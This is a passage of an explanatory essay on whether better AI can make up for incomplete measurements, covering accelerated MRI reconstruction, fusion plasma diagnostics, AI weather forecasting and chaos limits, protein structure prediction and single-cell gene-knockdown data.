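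Iagaru and colleagues avoid this problem with a test that doesn't need the true image. A user takes a detail from another picture, removes the part that the instrument would have recorded, and pastes the remainder into the reconstruction. If the result still looks realistic, no method could tell from the readings whether the detail is there. They tried this on satellite images that software had sharpened from 10-metre to 2.5-metre pixels. Buildings in good and bad condition gave nearly the same reading, so any condition shown in the sharpened image is a guess. When they tried to erase a group of houses, the houses only blurred, because they showed up clearly in the readings. An analyst can therefore trust that something is there. The test needs a linear instrument whose workings are known, and a person to judge what looks realistic.

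Stability is a separate worry. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2019) argued in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* that deep learning typically gives unstable reconstructions, in which a tiny change to the input can cause a large error in the image. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) found that the problem persists in recent generative models. Small, deliberately designed disturbances that looked like random noise easily made the models invent features, which the usual measures of image quality did not reliably detect.

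Haller and colleagues reply that a real scanner is extremely unlikely to produce noise tailored this way, and that other studies found deep-learning reconstructions fairly robust. They are probably right about the noise. But making a network ignore small changes in its input could also make it miss a small lesion, which may change the readings no more than noise does. Iagaru and colleagues prove that a method that is too stable will also invent or miss details.

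### What radiologists find in faster scans

In practice, doctors must still be able to find disease in the reconstructed scans. In *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI*, van Lohuizen, Fransen and colleagues (2026) had eight experienced radiologists read scans of 120 patients, 25 of whom had clinically significant cancer. The researchers trained their AI on 312 scans from New York and tested it on patients in Groningen, deleting data to imitate scans three and six times faster. At six times the speed, a three-to-nine-minute scan would take roughly 30 to 90 seconds.

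They scored detection as the probability that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen patient with cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Speed | Main scan alone | With a second type of scan at normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Three times faster | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Six times faster | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The drop in the first column was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and van Lohuizen and colleagues conclude that sixfold acceleration preserved detection. That conclusion is too generous, because a study with 25 cancers can't rule out a real loss of the size they observed. With the main scan alone, radiologists put the two patients in the wrong order 14% of the time at normal speed and 20% at sixfold speed. Their interval for the sixfold difference runs from a gain of 0.05 to a loss of 0.12. Its midpoint is a loss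 of about 0.04, although the scores in the table differ by 0.06. The second column is more reassuring because it is closer to normal practice, and there another measurement seems to have made up for much of what the fast scan lost.

The radiologists rated the threefold images as sharper and less noisy than the originals, but did not detect cancer any better with them. Processing can make an image easier to look at, but it cannot add information about the patient that the measurements lack, a limit known as the data-processing inequality.

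Much of what the AI restored was never in the null space, because the data the researchers deleted were partly redundant. A normal scan in Groningen repeats each measurement three times and averages the results. The threefold version kept one repeat, so it had more random noise but lost no spatial frequencies. The sixfold version also skipped half of the remaining lines of frequencies, but the scanner has 10 to 30 receiving coils in different positions, and their overlapping readings help to fill the gaps. The network's pictures also had to fit the raw data. Van Lohuizen and colleagues describe this as a protection against hallucination, but by the argument of Bhadra and colleagues, it protects only the measured part of the picture.

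Results are better when scans are sped up less. *Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols* gave 88 patients real scans at normal, double and fourfold speed. Radiologists found 98–100% of shoulder tendon tears at double speed and 95–98% at fourfold speed, depending on the reader. *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models* simulated double speed and had two neuroradiologists score the normal and simulated images without knowing which were which. The scores were close, but they measured how clear the images looked, not whether the readers missed a stroke.

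One would expect trouble with small lesions, but few studies have looked for it. Haller and colleagues reviewed 93 studies of commercial software, which vendors had supplied on request, and found that only 29% clearly examined small lesions. In one of these studies, which used an unusual scanning protocol, readers missed five of 94 brain tumours on the accelerated images, and tumours under 4 millimetres were the most likely to be missed. The review also shows a patient whose tiny tumours disappeared on an accelerated follow-up scan but were visible again on the next standard one.

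Haller and colleagues judge hallucinations to be "probably rare" at the speeds hospitals use, two to four times normal, but say they have been poorly investigated. At speeds up to 100 times normal, even large tumours can disappear from the image. Two of the review's seven authors have financial ties to medical AI companies, which is a reason to want independent trials. Iagaru and colleagues cite a study of one commercial product, Deep Resolve Boost, in which image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated brain sequences, but 84.8% had new artefacts. Most artefacts are not false lesions, but a few could have been mistaken for disease, which doctors ruled out using other images from the same examination.

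### Marking the doubtful parts

Even when an AI can't recover a detail, it can mark that part of the image as uncertain. *QUTCC* (2025) describes a network that gives a range of values for each pixel instead of a single value. The developers adjust the ranges using scans for which they have the true image, until the ranges contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. In one MRI example, the network invented a feature but also marked that area as highly uncertain. A radiologist who could see this uncertainty could ignore the feature or scan the area again for longer, which would be active sensing.

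Ranges that are right 90% of the time on average can still be wrong across a small lesion. An image 320 pixels square has 102,400 pixels, so the ranges may be wrong for 10,240 of them, and a small lesion may cover only 25. The calibration also holds only for patients and scanners like those the developers used. Even so, providing ranges is a real improvement over showing a sharp picture with no warning, and better AI can do this without a better scanner.

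### One instrument inferred from five others

Fusion researchers have used AI to estimate one instrument's readings from those of others. The DIII-D reactor in California confines extremely hot gas, or plasma, with magnets. Bursts at the plasma's edge can send damaging heat to the wall in less than a thousandth of a second. The best instrument for studying the edge fires a laser into the plasma and analyses the scattered light, a technique called Thomson scattering. It measures electron density and temperature at many points, but only about 200 times a second, so a whole burst can pass between two laser pulses.

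Jalalvand, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Super-Resolution*, used a neural network called Diag2Diag to fill the gaps between laser pulses. They used data from 4,000 plasma experiments and matched each pulse with the latest readings from five other kinds of instrument. The network learned to predict the laser's measurements from those readings alone. Because some of the other instruments take hundreds of thousands of readings a second or more, the researchers could run the network between pulses and produce up to a million estimates a second. The predictions accounted for 92% of the variation in the laser's measurements.

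The extra detail came partly from the other instruments, which had recorded the bursts. One measures the total density along a beam through the plasma, and another picks up microwaves that depend on the plasma's temperature, so both respond to the same events as the laser. The training data also contained more about bursts than the laser's slow rate suggests. A pulse every 5 milliseconds catches a 1-millisecond burst about one time in five, each time at a different stage. Thousands of these snapshots can show how density and temperature change through a burst, even if the laser never followed one from start to finish.

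Jalalvand and colleagues checked this in an experiment with more than 20 nearly identical bursts. They combined the laser's snapshots into one composite burst, and the network's estimates for a single burst followed it closely. The estimates also agreed with laser measurements from a special mode that fires a few pulses at up to 10,000 a second. These are good tests, but they used the same machine that produced the training data. The figure of a million estimates a second also makes the method look better than it is, because two of the five instruments are much slower and the researchers held their readings constant between samples.

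The correlation could fail even if every instrument worked perfectly. If density falls at one point on the beam and rises by the same amount at another, the total along the beam stays the same. DIII-D has four such measurements, which together with the temperature readings narrow down the possible density profiles. The network estimates the rest from how plasmas behaved in past experiments. If a plasma behaved in a new way, or an instrument drifted after training, the estimates could be wrong but still look plausible.

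In the method's most ambitious application, Jalalvand and colleagues used the estimates to support a theory that magnetic fields suppress the bursts by flattening the density and temperature in narrow regions near the edge. The estimates broadly matched a simulation, with some discrepancies in the density. They are weaker evidence than direct laser measurements would be, because the theory concerns behaviour that the laser alone could not resolve clearly.

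The researchers also hope that the method will let future reactors run with fewer instruments, since space and money will be limited. It could supply the missing measurements when a laser breaks down. But if a reactor never had the laser, the method would have no laser measurements from that reactor to train on. The builders would have to trust a correlation from another machine, or install the laser long enough to check that the correlation holds.

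## Weather forecasting from incomplete observations

Several times a day, weather services reconstruct the state of the whole atmosphere from scattered measurements. This is an inverse problem like MRI reconstruction, but much larger and with no complete scan to check the result against. Forecasts can be checked against the actual weather within days, so there are plenty of scores for comparing better reasoning with better measurement. The claim of a hard limit is also more familiar in weather forecasting than anywhere else, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small errors grow.

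### From observations to a forecast

A forecast starts from an initial condition, which is an estimate of the present temperature, wind, humidity and pressure at every point on a grid. The observations come from satellites, balloons, aircraft, ships and ground stations, and they cover the globe unevenly. Many of the instruments don't measure the quantity the forecaster needs. A microwave sounder on a satellite, for example, records radiation from a thick layer of air, and software infers the temperatures inside that layer.

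Weather centres fill gaps in their observations by data assimilation. Every six hours, they combine millions of new observations with a short forecast from the previous cycle and look for the state that best fits both, called the analysis (Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026, *HealDA*). The forecast acts as a prior, so over an ocean with few instruments the analysis is largely what a physical model predicted, including information carried over from earlier observations upwind.

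The number of measurements is a poor guide to how well they determine the state of the atmosphere. HealDA, an AI system that produces analyses, estimates 74 quantities at 49,152 places, or 3.6 million numbers, from about 10 million measurements taken over 24 hours. It has nearly three measurements for every unknown, but many of them are nearly redundant, and other parts of the state are not measured directly. HealDA falls furthest behind the conventional analysis on the height of pressure surfaces, which it has to infer from temperature, humidity and the balance between them.

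In conventional forecasting, a physical model then solves the equations of motion and heat forward in time from the analysis. The whole procedure takes a lot of computing. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) needs about an hour on roughly 1,800 computer nodes to produce the set of analyses for its main ensemble, a group of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. HealDA produces one analysis in under a second on a single chip.

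### Learning from a reconstructed past

GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind, replaces the physical model in the last step. It learned from ERA5, a reanalysis in which ECMWF combined old observations with a physical model to reconstruct past weather on a regular grid. GraphCast takes two states of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the state six hours later. For a ten-day forecast, the software runs this step 40 times, feeding each prediction back in. GraphCast has no physics equations built in, but a physical model helped produce the data it learned from.

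As training data, ERA5 therefore has both kinds of error. *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that analyses have known biases, especially in rainfall and surface temperature. A network trained on ERA5 learns these biases, and testing it against ERA5 won't reveal them.

Weather forecasts are very good despite incomplete observations. Gupta and colleagues note that two AI systems, GenCast and FourCastNet3, have outperformed ECMWF's physical ensemble while starting from conventional analyses. The improvement came from the forecasting step and needed no new instruments, which makes it one of the clearest examples in this field of AI making up for imperfect observations.

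Google's WeatherNext 3 now runs operationally. Rasp and colleagues measured its forecasts with a score that compares the full range of predicted outcomes with what happened, where lower is better. At weather stations left out of its training data, its score for temperature two metres above the ground was up to 40% lower than that of ECMWF's physical ensemble. In a test from 1 July to 11 August 2026, it beat ECMWF's own AI ensemble by roughly 10% on upper-air variables in the first forecast week. The test lasted only six weeks, and ECMWF didn't run it. WeatherNext 3 can forecast about six hours further ahead than WeatherNext 2, released a little over a year earlier, with the same accuracy. That is around twice the rate of improvement of traditional forecasting, which gained about a day per decade.

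The size of an improvement depends on what the forecast is scored against. WeatherNext 3's rainfall scores improved by up to 60% against a satellite product that was part of its training data, 30% against American radar and 10% against rain gauges. The gauge test used 24-hour totals instead of six-hour ones, which may explain part of the difference. Gupta and colleagues found that ECMWF's ensemble scores 0.41 on next-day surface temperature against ERA5 and 0.30 against ECMWF's own analysis. They warn that choices like this can shift a system's apparent skill by 12 to 24 hours, as much as a decade of traditional progress.

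### Forecasting from raw observations

An analysis can carry a physical model's biases, so several groups have tried learning from the observations themselves. They differ in how much of the traditional forecasting system they keep. *Skillful high-resolution weather forecasting independent of physical models* (Zhao, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ObsCast, a Microsoft system that covers one region at a time. *OCELOT* (Gholoubi, McLaren and colleagues, 2026) describes a global research prototype of the same name from NOAA, the American weather agency.

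| System | What it drops | What it still needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 3 | the wait for the next analysis | ECMWF's analysis, plus satellite images | about 10% better than ECMWF's AI ensemble in week one |
| HealDA | conventional data assimilation | ERA5 for training and a separate forecast model | loses less than a day of lead time |
| ObsCast | all physical-model data, in training and use | dense stations, radar and satellites | beats physical models on most surface scores up to 18 hours |
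| OCELOT | gridded analyses, in training and use | quality-controlled observations | 12-hour temperature error of 3.64 °C, against 2.83 °C for a physical model |

WeatherNext 3 keeps the conventional analysis but adds recent images from geostationary satellites. An analysis is between 6 and 12 hours old by the time anyone can use it, while a satellite image is about an hour old. Adding the images lets WeatherNext 3 issue a new forecast every hour, which gains two to three hours for rainfall. Its developers also trained it on readings from thousands of ground stations, which initially led to strong biases in places with few stations, such as the Andes and the Himalayas. They fixed most of this by adding simulated stations at 2,000 random locations each hour, with values from ECMWF's gridded data, so that a physical model supplied the prior where there were no real stations.

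ObsCast uses no such help. One network learns to fill in a detailed map of surface weather from stations, radar and satellites, and a second learns to predict how the map will change. At stations left out of training, the map's error was lower than that of NOAA's surface analysis by 5.9% for temperature and 31.5% for humidity. The forecasts beat NOAA's high-resolution regional model on most variables out to 18 hours, although the regional model was slightly better on temperature after 14 hours. For rain, ObsCast's forecasts were better for the first four to eight hours.

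ObsCast's errors are larger than the regional model's along the Canadian border at longer lead times. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the lack of continuous information about weather entering the region. The large-scale disturbances that dominate forecast errors can move at about 50 metres a second, or 3,240 kilometres in 18 hours, so a forecast for Minnesota may depend on air that is now over the Arctic. ObsCast takes in some satellite and balloon data from a wider area, but evidently not enough to replace a global model.

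OCELOT has the harder task of covering the globe. It predicts what each instrument will record next, such as the brightness a satellite will measure or the temperature at a given station, rather than values on a grid. Twelve hours ahead, its typical temperature error is 3.64 °C, compared with 2.83 °C for NOAA's physical model and 6.66 °C for repeating the station's last reading. Repeating the last reading is a weak baseline at twelve hours because it usually means using a daytime temperature to predict a nighttime one, or the reverse. At three hours, it has an error of 2.51 °C, lower than both OCELOT and the physical model.

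Some of OCELOT's disadvantage is unrelated to instruments. The first version had no map of mountains or coastlines, so it had to infer from the readings whether a station was on a hill. It also uses only the last 12 hours of observations, while a conventional system carries older information forward in its short forecasts. Gholoubi and colleagues plan to add elevation and a map of land and sea, which cost almost nothing and should improve the prior considerably.

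ECMWF works on the same approach, which it calls direct-to-observations prediction. Its GraphDOP was the first global system of this kind, and Pinnington and colleagues described a newer one, AIFS-DOP, in June 2026. Rasp and colleagues, who cite that work, call the results from observation-driven systems promising, but say most global ones are not yet operational or have coarser grids than physical models. So far, a network can forecast without physical theory for a few hours over a country with many instruments, but over the whole globe the physical model still supplies something that the observations and the network together don't.

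### How fast the errors grow

In a chaotic system, two nearly identical states move apart at an accelerating rate. If errors double every d days, an initial error E₀ grows after t days to

E(t) = E₀ × 2^(t/d)

until it is as large as the difference between two random days in the same season, when the forecast has become useless. Suppose errors double every 1.5 days. A starting state with a tenth of the error then takes 1.5 × log₂(10), or about 5 days, to become as bad as the original one. Another tenfold improvement buys another 5 days.

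Reducing random error tenfold by averaging takes a hundred times as many independent readings. Extending the forecast by ten days would take two such reductions, and so ten thousand times as many readings. But the formula sets no limit on how far ahead someone could forecast if they could keep improving the starting state.

In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that the real atmosphere is worse than this, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. A thunderstorm can change completely in an hour, while a large weather system takes days. Suppose that errors in features 1,000 kilometres across need 5 days to spoil the forecast of features twice that size, and that each halving of the size cuts the time to 0.63 of what it was, a ratio that follows from a standard theory of turbulence. Instruments that capture everything down to 2,000 kilometres then give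 a 5-day forecast. Instruments that capture everything down to 1,000 kilometres add 3.15 days, because errors from the 500-kilometre features must first climb to 1,000 kilometres. The next halving adds about 2 days, and the total for perfect instruments is

5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 ÷ (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

After ten halvings, the instruments capture everything down to about 2 kilometres, and all further halvings combined would add about two hours to the forecast range. If the gain did not shrink with each halving, the total would grow without limit. The argument therefore depends on how quickly small-scale errors spread to larger scales.

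*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) traces the two-week limit on weather forecasts to a 1966 report based on an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. It adds that Lorenz's 1969 model left out processes that matter for large storms, as Lorenz later acknowledged. Later estimates of the limit are a little longer. One study found that a tenfold improvement in today's estimates of the atmosphere's starting state would extend useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to about 15 days. Experiments in which a detailed physical model is used to predict a copy of itself give 17 days for the middle latitudes and over 20 for the tropics.

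### A bad start or a bad model

A forecast can fail because it started from the wrong state or because the model moved that state forward wrongly. More or better observations mainly help with the first problem. Gupta and colleagues write the two together as

error after time t ≈ initial error × e^((λ + δλ)t)

where λ is the atmosphere's own rate of error growth, equivalent to errors doubling about once a day, and δλ is whatever a faulty model adds.

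To isolate the effect of the starting state, researchers ran each forecasting network from two analyses, ERA5's and HealDA's. HealDA's error for the pressure field was about twice the typical difference between ECMWF's operational analysis and ERA5. If errors double daily, doubling the initial error should reduce forecast lead time by about a day. FourCastNet3 lost 12 to 18 hours, and two other networks lost 12 to 24. The two error curves were almost parallel, so errors grew at about the same rate from both starts, and HealDA's forecasts were worse because their initial errors were larger.

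HealDA uses fewer instruments than ECMWF, but it had also partly memorised its training data. Its errors in large-scale patterns were much smaller for a year in that data than for a new year. Twenty years of reanalysis contain only about 7,300 days, and many of those days resemble the ones before and after them because the atmosphere's largest patterns change slowly. Gupta and colleagues think the best remedy is more training data. They point to another AI model that overfitted when trained on 10 years of simulated weather but did much better with 100. If simulated years also help HealDA, some of the missing training data could come from theory and computing power instead of another century of measurements. The researchers still expect that HealDA will need added information to beat the conventional analysis rather than imitate it.

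HealDA's observations lacked data from two kinds of microwave sounder for weeks at a time in 2022, probably because of a processing mistake in the published dataset. During these gaps, HealDA's error rose by 5–10% for most variables and by more for the pressure field, so data from other instruments evidently made up for much of the loss.

Almeida, Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, withheld observations from Aardvark Weather, a system that produces forecasts from raw observations. They added one source of random variation to the part that estimates the initial state and another to the part that moves it forward in time. They then drew seven versions of the initial state and ran seven forecasts from each. Differences between the seven groups of forecasts reflect uncertainty about the initial state, and differences within a group reflect uncertainty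 about the model.

By this measure, the observations account for only 13% of the forecast's variance after one day and 4% after ten. Almeida and colleagues describe these figures as lower bounds, so they may overstate how much AI alone could improve forecasts. The seven initial states differed from each other by much less than their actual errors, which means the system understated the uncertainty in its starting point. When they trained the forecasting part differently, so that it could not absorb this uncertainty, the first-day share rose to 25%. The forecasting part also adds new random variation every day, which accumulates.

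They then removed one type of observation at a time. The most influential was IASI, an infrared instrument on weather satellites. Without it, the part of the variance that came from the observations rose by 66–84% over the first four days, but the total variance hardly changed. This could mean that the forecast is robust to losing IASI or that it is overconfident, and the spread alone isn't enough to tell which. Removing the weather balloons changed every part of the variance by about 1% or less.

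Balloon data may contain much more useful information than Aardvark extracts. The experiment measures only how much this network uses the data, so it does not show that forecasting can do without balloons. Conventional systems use them, along with aircraft and satellite-navigation signals, to estimate the pressure field. Aardvark receives no aircraft or navigation data and gives the balloons little weight, and it falls furthest behind ECMWF's ensemble on the pressure field.

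A conventional withholding experiment repeats months of assimilation and forecasting for each instrument, while this one took a few hours on a single chip. As the networks get better at using each instrument, weather services could run hundreds of these tests to decide where a new instrument would help most. Better AI would then make new sensors more valuable, because fewer would be put in the wrong place.

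### Starting states chosen with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim seem at first to have broken the two-week limit without any new observations. They took 732 forecasts, two for every day of 2020, and adjusted each starting state until GraphCast's forecast matched what had actually happened. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run GraphCast from ERA5's starting state and measure the error L against the weather that followed.
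2. Calculate how L would change with each number in the starting state x.
3. Move all the numbers slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeat.

In symbols, each round replaces x with

x − η × ∂L/∂x

where η sets the size of the step. They began by matching the first two days and extended the match by three days at a time, with up to 100 rounds at each stage.

The squared error at ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in all 732 cases. The typical error in ordinary units therefore fell by about 63%. In a subset of 61 forecasts matched to 32 days of weather, the forecasts kept some skill until day 33 and met a common standard of usefulness until day 27.5.

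Nobody could have issued these forecasts at the time, because the first step uses the weather of the following weeks. Once the outcome is known, a search can always find starting conditions that lead to it. If the model has errors, the search will find the wrong starting conditions and still reach the right outcome. Chaos makes the search easier, because a tiny change to the starting conditions can lead to almost any forecast within a couple of weeks.

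Most of the forecasts were adjusted to match the weather of only the first 14 days. Because of this, they were about as accurate on day 15 as an ordinary forecast is on day 5. Their errors then grew much as an ordinary forecast's do, and they stayed more accurate than ordinary forecasts until about day 30.

The adjustments contain some real information about the atmosphere. On average they strengthened the circulation in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics, and separate balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 makes part of this circulation too weak. Forecasters could already apply this average correction, but when Vonich and Hakim added it to the ordinary starting states, the error over 30 days fell by only 1–2%. Nearly all of the 86% reduction came from corrections specific to one moment, which nobody knows how to find in advance.

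They also gave the adjusted states to Pangu-Weather, a network with a different design. If the adjustments had only brought the starting states closer to the truth, Pangu-Weather should have gained about as much as GraphCast. At day four, when Pangu-Weather's gain was largest, its squared error fell by 21%, while GraphCast's fell by 62%. Part of the difference arises because Pangu-Weather uses only one of the two adjusted time steps and not all of the adjusted variables. But part of the correction must have been compensating for GraphCast's own faults. An earlier study had found similar gains in both networks, but that result was misleading because it came from a single heatwave.

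The two researchers took up this question in a follow-up from November 2026, Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. This time they also tried leaving the starting state alone and adjusting GraphCast itself to fit each known outcome. Over ten days, for 36 starting dates in 2017, the results were:

| What they adjusted | Reduction in squared error |
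|---|---|
| The starting state only | 79% |
| The model only | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| The model, with a new correction each day | 87% |

Adjusting either the starting state or the model can therefore make up for errors in the other almost perfectly, so a good fit doesn't show which of them was wrong. Changing just 1,536 numbers in GraphCast, about 0.004% of the total, cut the error at day ten by 71%. Those changes fitted GraphCast to one particular ten-day stretch of weather, so they don't show that it was close to forecasting nearly perfectly in general.

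To separate the two sources of error, Vonich and Hakim used Pangu-Weather as a referee. They kept a change to the starting state only if it improved both networks' forecasts. If it helped GraphCast alone, they rejected it and adjusted GraphCast instead. With the referee, the gain that GraphCast got from the new starting state fell from 79% to 31%, and Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. (These figures are in ordinary rather than squared error, so this 21% is a bigger improvement than the one in the first study.)

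On a rough reading, well under half of the original gain came from a better starting state, and the rest came from compensating for GraphCast's own errors. The starting state's share may be even smaller, because both networks learned from the same reanalysis, and a correction for a fault they share would pass the second network's check. The effect of adjusting the model is also hard to separate from that of the starting state. Together, the checked starting state and the adjusted model cut GraphCast's error by 75%, but the adjusted model alone improved the first day by 7% and made day five 9% worse.

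In the first paper, they argued that if errors in small features really ruined large-scale forecasts within two weeks, no starting state could track the real atmosphere for 30 days. They took their result as a sign that these errors may spread to larger scales only weakly, which would remove the main support for Lorenz's limit. In the follow-up, they are more doubtful and ask where meaningful tracking ends and overfitting begins. GraphCast can't settle this by itself, because the version they used has a one-degree grid (about 110 kilometres at the equator), which is too coarse to contain the small features whose errors worried Lorenz.

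### What chaos leaves to a better forecaster

In an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos would limit even a superintelligence's predictions, and weather strongly supports their argument. The argument holds even without Lorenz's finite horizon. If errors double every 1.5 days, a 60-day forecast as good as today's 10-day forecast needs a starting state about ten billion times more accurate. ERA5's estimated uncertainty for temperature about a kilometre and a half above the ground is a third of a degree, and it would have to fall to about 30 trillionths of a degree everywhere at once. An AI could not reach that accuracy from the present observations, however much it reasoned about them.

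Weather also supports Sotala's reply that people may be nowhere near the limits of prediction, even though forecasting is one of the things they do best. The 40% improvement at ground stations came mostly from better use of existing measurements. Almeida and colleagues tested how useful forecasts are for decisions about extreme weather, on a scale where 0 is no better than knowing the usual climate and 1 is a perfect forecast. At ten days, Aardvark's single best guess scored 0.07, while the version that gave probabilities scored 0.32 with the same instruments. That is still well short of perfect, but much more useful to someone deciding whether to protect a crop or reschedule a shipment.

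The two arguments are compatible. Because weather is chaotic, even a huge gain in accuracy extends a forecast only modestly. A forecaster whose estimate of the starting state was a thousand times more accurate than its rival's could forecast about 15 days further ahead, or less if Lorenz was right. The value of those extra days depends on the decision. If a city needs four days to evacuate, extending a reliable storm track forecast from three days to five could save thousands of lives, while extending it from 20 days to 22 would save hardly anyone. A very capable AI could also revise its plan as it gathers new measurements, for example by sending an aircraft into the storm the next day, if one is available.

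## Protein structures and cell responses

Weather services have decades of daily records covering the whole globe. Molecular biologists have equally good records for some questions and almost none for others. AI can now predict the shapes of most proteins about as accurately as laboratories measure them. It is much worse at predicting how a cell will respond when someone switches off one of its genes. For several years, the most elaborate models did no better than simple averages.

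### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, explain that the sequence of amino acids contains all the information needed to determine the shape, yet for half a century nobody could reliably work out the shape from it. In principle, a computer could simulate the physics of folding. *Starting at Go* reports that by about 2010 researchers had concluded that simulation would not reach atomic accuracy without something like a quantum computer, and had turned to statistical clues from evolution.

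Most human proteins have relatives in mice, fish or yeast, with slightly different sequences. Biologists line these sequences up so that matching positions form columns. Suppose positions 12 and 87 touch in the folded protein, and attract because one has a positive charge and the other a negative one. A mutation that makes both charges negative will push them apart and may ruin the protein, unless a second mutation makes the originally negative one positive. Over millions of years, the two columns therefore tend to change together. If half of 1,000 relatives have a positive charge at position 12 and a negative one at position 87, and the other half have the reverse, we can work out the charge in either column from the other, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If the columns varied independently, their mutual information would be close to zero.

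Such correlations can mislead. If position 12 touches 87 and 87 touches 140, then 12 and 140 may also change together without touching. To learn which patterns indicate real contact, a network needs examples with known answers. These came from laboratories, which over decades had worked out the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, often spending months or years on each, and put the results in a public archive.

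Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 learned from both kinds of record (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). One part of the network, the Evoformer, computes how positions in the protein relate to each other in evolution and in space. The structure module then builds a three-dimensional model. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* adds that the network feeds its output back in three times to improve the result. The network can also use the known structure of a related protein as a template.

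Biologists have tested methods for predicting protein structures every two years since 1994 in a contest called CASP. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* explains that contestants predict structures from sequences while other groups are still determining those structures in the laboratory, and independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results. At the 2020 contest, CASP14, AlphaFold 2 had a total score of 244.0 and the runner-up had 92.1. Another score, with a maximum of 100, measures how many amino acids are close to their true positions. AlphaFold 2 scored above 90 on this measure for about 70% of the proteins, and *Where to From Here?* treats scores that high as equal to or better than experimental accuracy.

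In the six years since that result, predicted structures have become an ordinary laboratory tool. By 2025, AlphaFold's public database covered the proteins of 48 organisms and most of a major reference collection. A later version of AlphaFold also predicts how proteins bind to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs.

For many proteins, AI has replaced a slow and expensive measurement, which is a strong success for the optimists. The information came from public laboratory work and from the sequences of living species, which preserve the results of evolutionary trial and error.

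### Few relatives and several shapes

Jumper and colleagues reported that AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when there are fewer than about 30 related sequences, and that having more than 100 adds little.

It is easy to see why a handful of sequences would be misleading. A protein of 200 amino acids has 19,900 pairs of positions. Suppose each position has two equally common variants, and the positions vary independently. In eight sequences, any given pair has a 1 in 128 chance of matching perfectly or being exact opposites. About 155 pairs would therefore look like contacts by chance alone. With 30 sequences, the expected number falls to 0.00004. (Real species share ancestors, so 30 real sequences provide less evidence than 30 independent ones.)

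This is a limit on learning from related proteins, and an AI could overcome it. A protein's sequence still determines its shape, so a system that modelled folding well enough might predict the shape without any related proteins. Models that learn from all known proteins at once might do this, because they can apply what they learned from one family to another.

Proteins that take several shapes cause a different problem. A transport protein in a cell's outer membrane may open to the outside, pick something up, close, and open to the inside. Experimenters often freeze or crystallise a protein in one of these states, so the archive may hold only that one. A network trained on the archive tends to predict a single shape, and it can't reliably predict how long the protein spends in each state or what makes it switch. Other proteins have stretches with no fixed shape, which a single structure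 can't properly describe.

### Counting molecules in a cell

A cell uses a gene by copying it into messenger RNA (mRNA), so biologists can estimate how active each gene is by counting its mRNA copies. In an experiment called Perturb-seq, they use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to alter different genes in different cells, then count the mRNA in each cell. Some versions raise a gene's activity, and others lower it (a "knockdown").

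The task is to predict, without an experiment, how knocking down a gene will change the activity of thousands of other genes. The model is given some untreated cells and the name of the gene. A good model could help to find drugs, many of which work by blocking the product of one gene. People have about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, so each type of cell has about 20,000 possible single knockdowns and 200 million possible pairs, which is too many to test.

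The counts are very noisy. Many methods detect a given mRNA molecule much less than half the time, according to *A measurement noise scaling law for cellular representation learning* (Gowri, Sadalski and colleagues, 2025). Suppose each cell contains 10 copies of some mRNA and the method detects each copy with probability 0.2. The average count is 2, and 11% of cells show no copies. If a knockdown halves the number of copies to 5, the average count falls to 1. A single cell with a count of 1 could easily be a cell with or without the knockdown, but the averages for 1,000 cells of each kind would be clearly different.

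Averaging also hides differences between cells. A drop in the average from 2 to 1 might mean that the gene became half as active in every cell, or that it shut down completely in half the cells and didn't change in the rest. Biologists can't check by counting the mRNA in the same cell before and after treatment, because the usual method breaks the cell open. They have to compare treated cells with different, untreated ones.

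Batch effects are differences in measurements caused by how or when a laboratory prepared its cells. If one laboratory's chemicals detect a gene twice as well as another's, the gene will look twice as active in the first laboratory's data. If each laboratory studied a different type of cell, a model can mistake this systematic error for a biological difference between the cell types.

### Two causes behind the same correlations

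Perfect counts would leave another gap, because most of the available data describe untreated cells. Suppose genes A, B and C vary in activity from cell to cell, and we measure each on a scale where the average is 0 and the typical spread is 1. In one possible arrangement, A controls B and B controls C:

A → B → C, with B = 0.8A + noise and C = 0.5B + noise

In another, B controls both of the others:

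A ← B → C, with A = 0.8B + noise and C = 0.5B + noise

Both arrangements give a correlation of 0.8 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 between A and C. If all the variation follows a bell curve, every other statistic is the same too. A model could analyze data from a billion untreated cells without identifying which arrangement is right. The difference matters to a company hoping to reduce C by blocking A, because its drug would work only in the first arrangement.

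An intervention can separate them. The table shows the average effect of lowering one gene's activity by 1 unit.

| Gene lowered | If A → B → C | If A ← B → C |
|---|---|---|
| A | B falls by 0.8, C by 0.4 | no change in B or C |
| B | C falls by 0.5, no change in A | A falls by 0.8, C by 0.5 |
| C | no change in A or B | no change in A or B |

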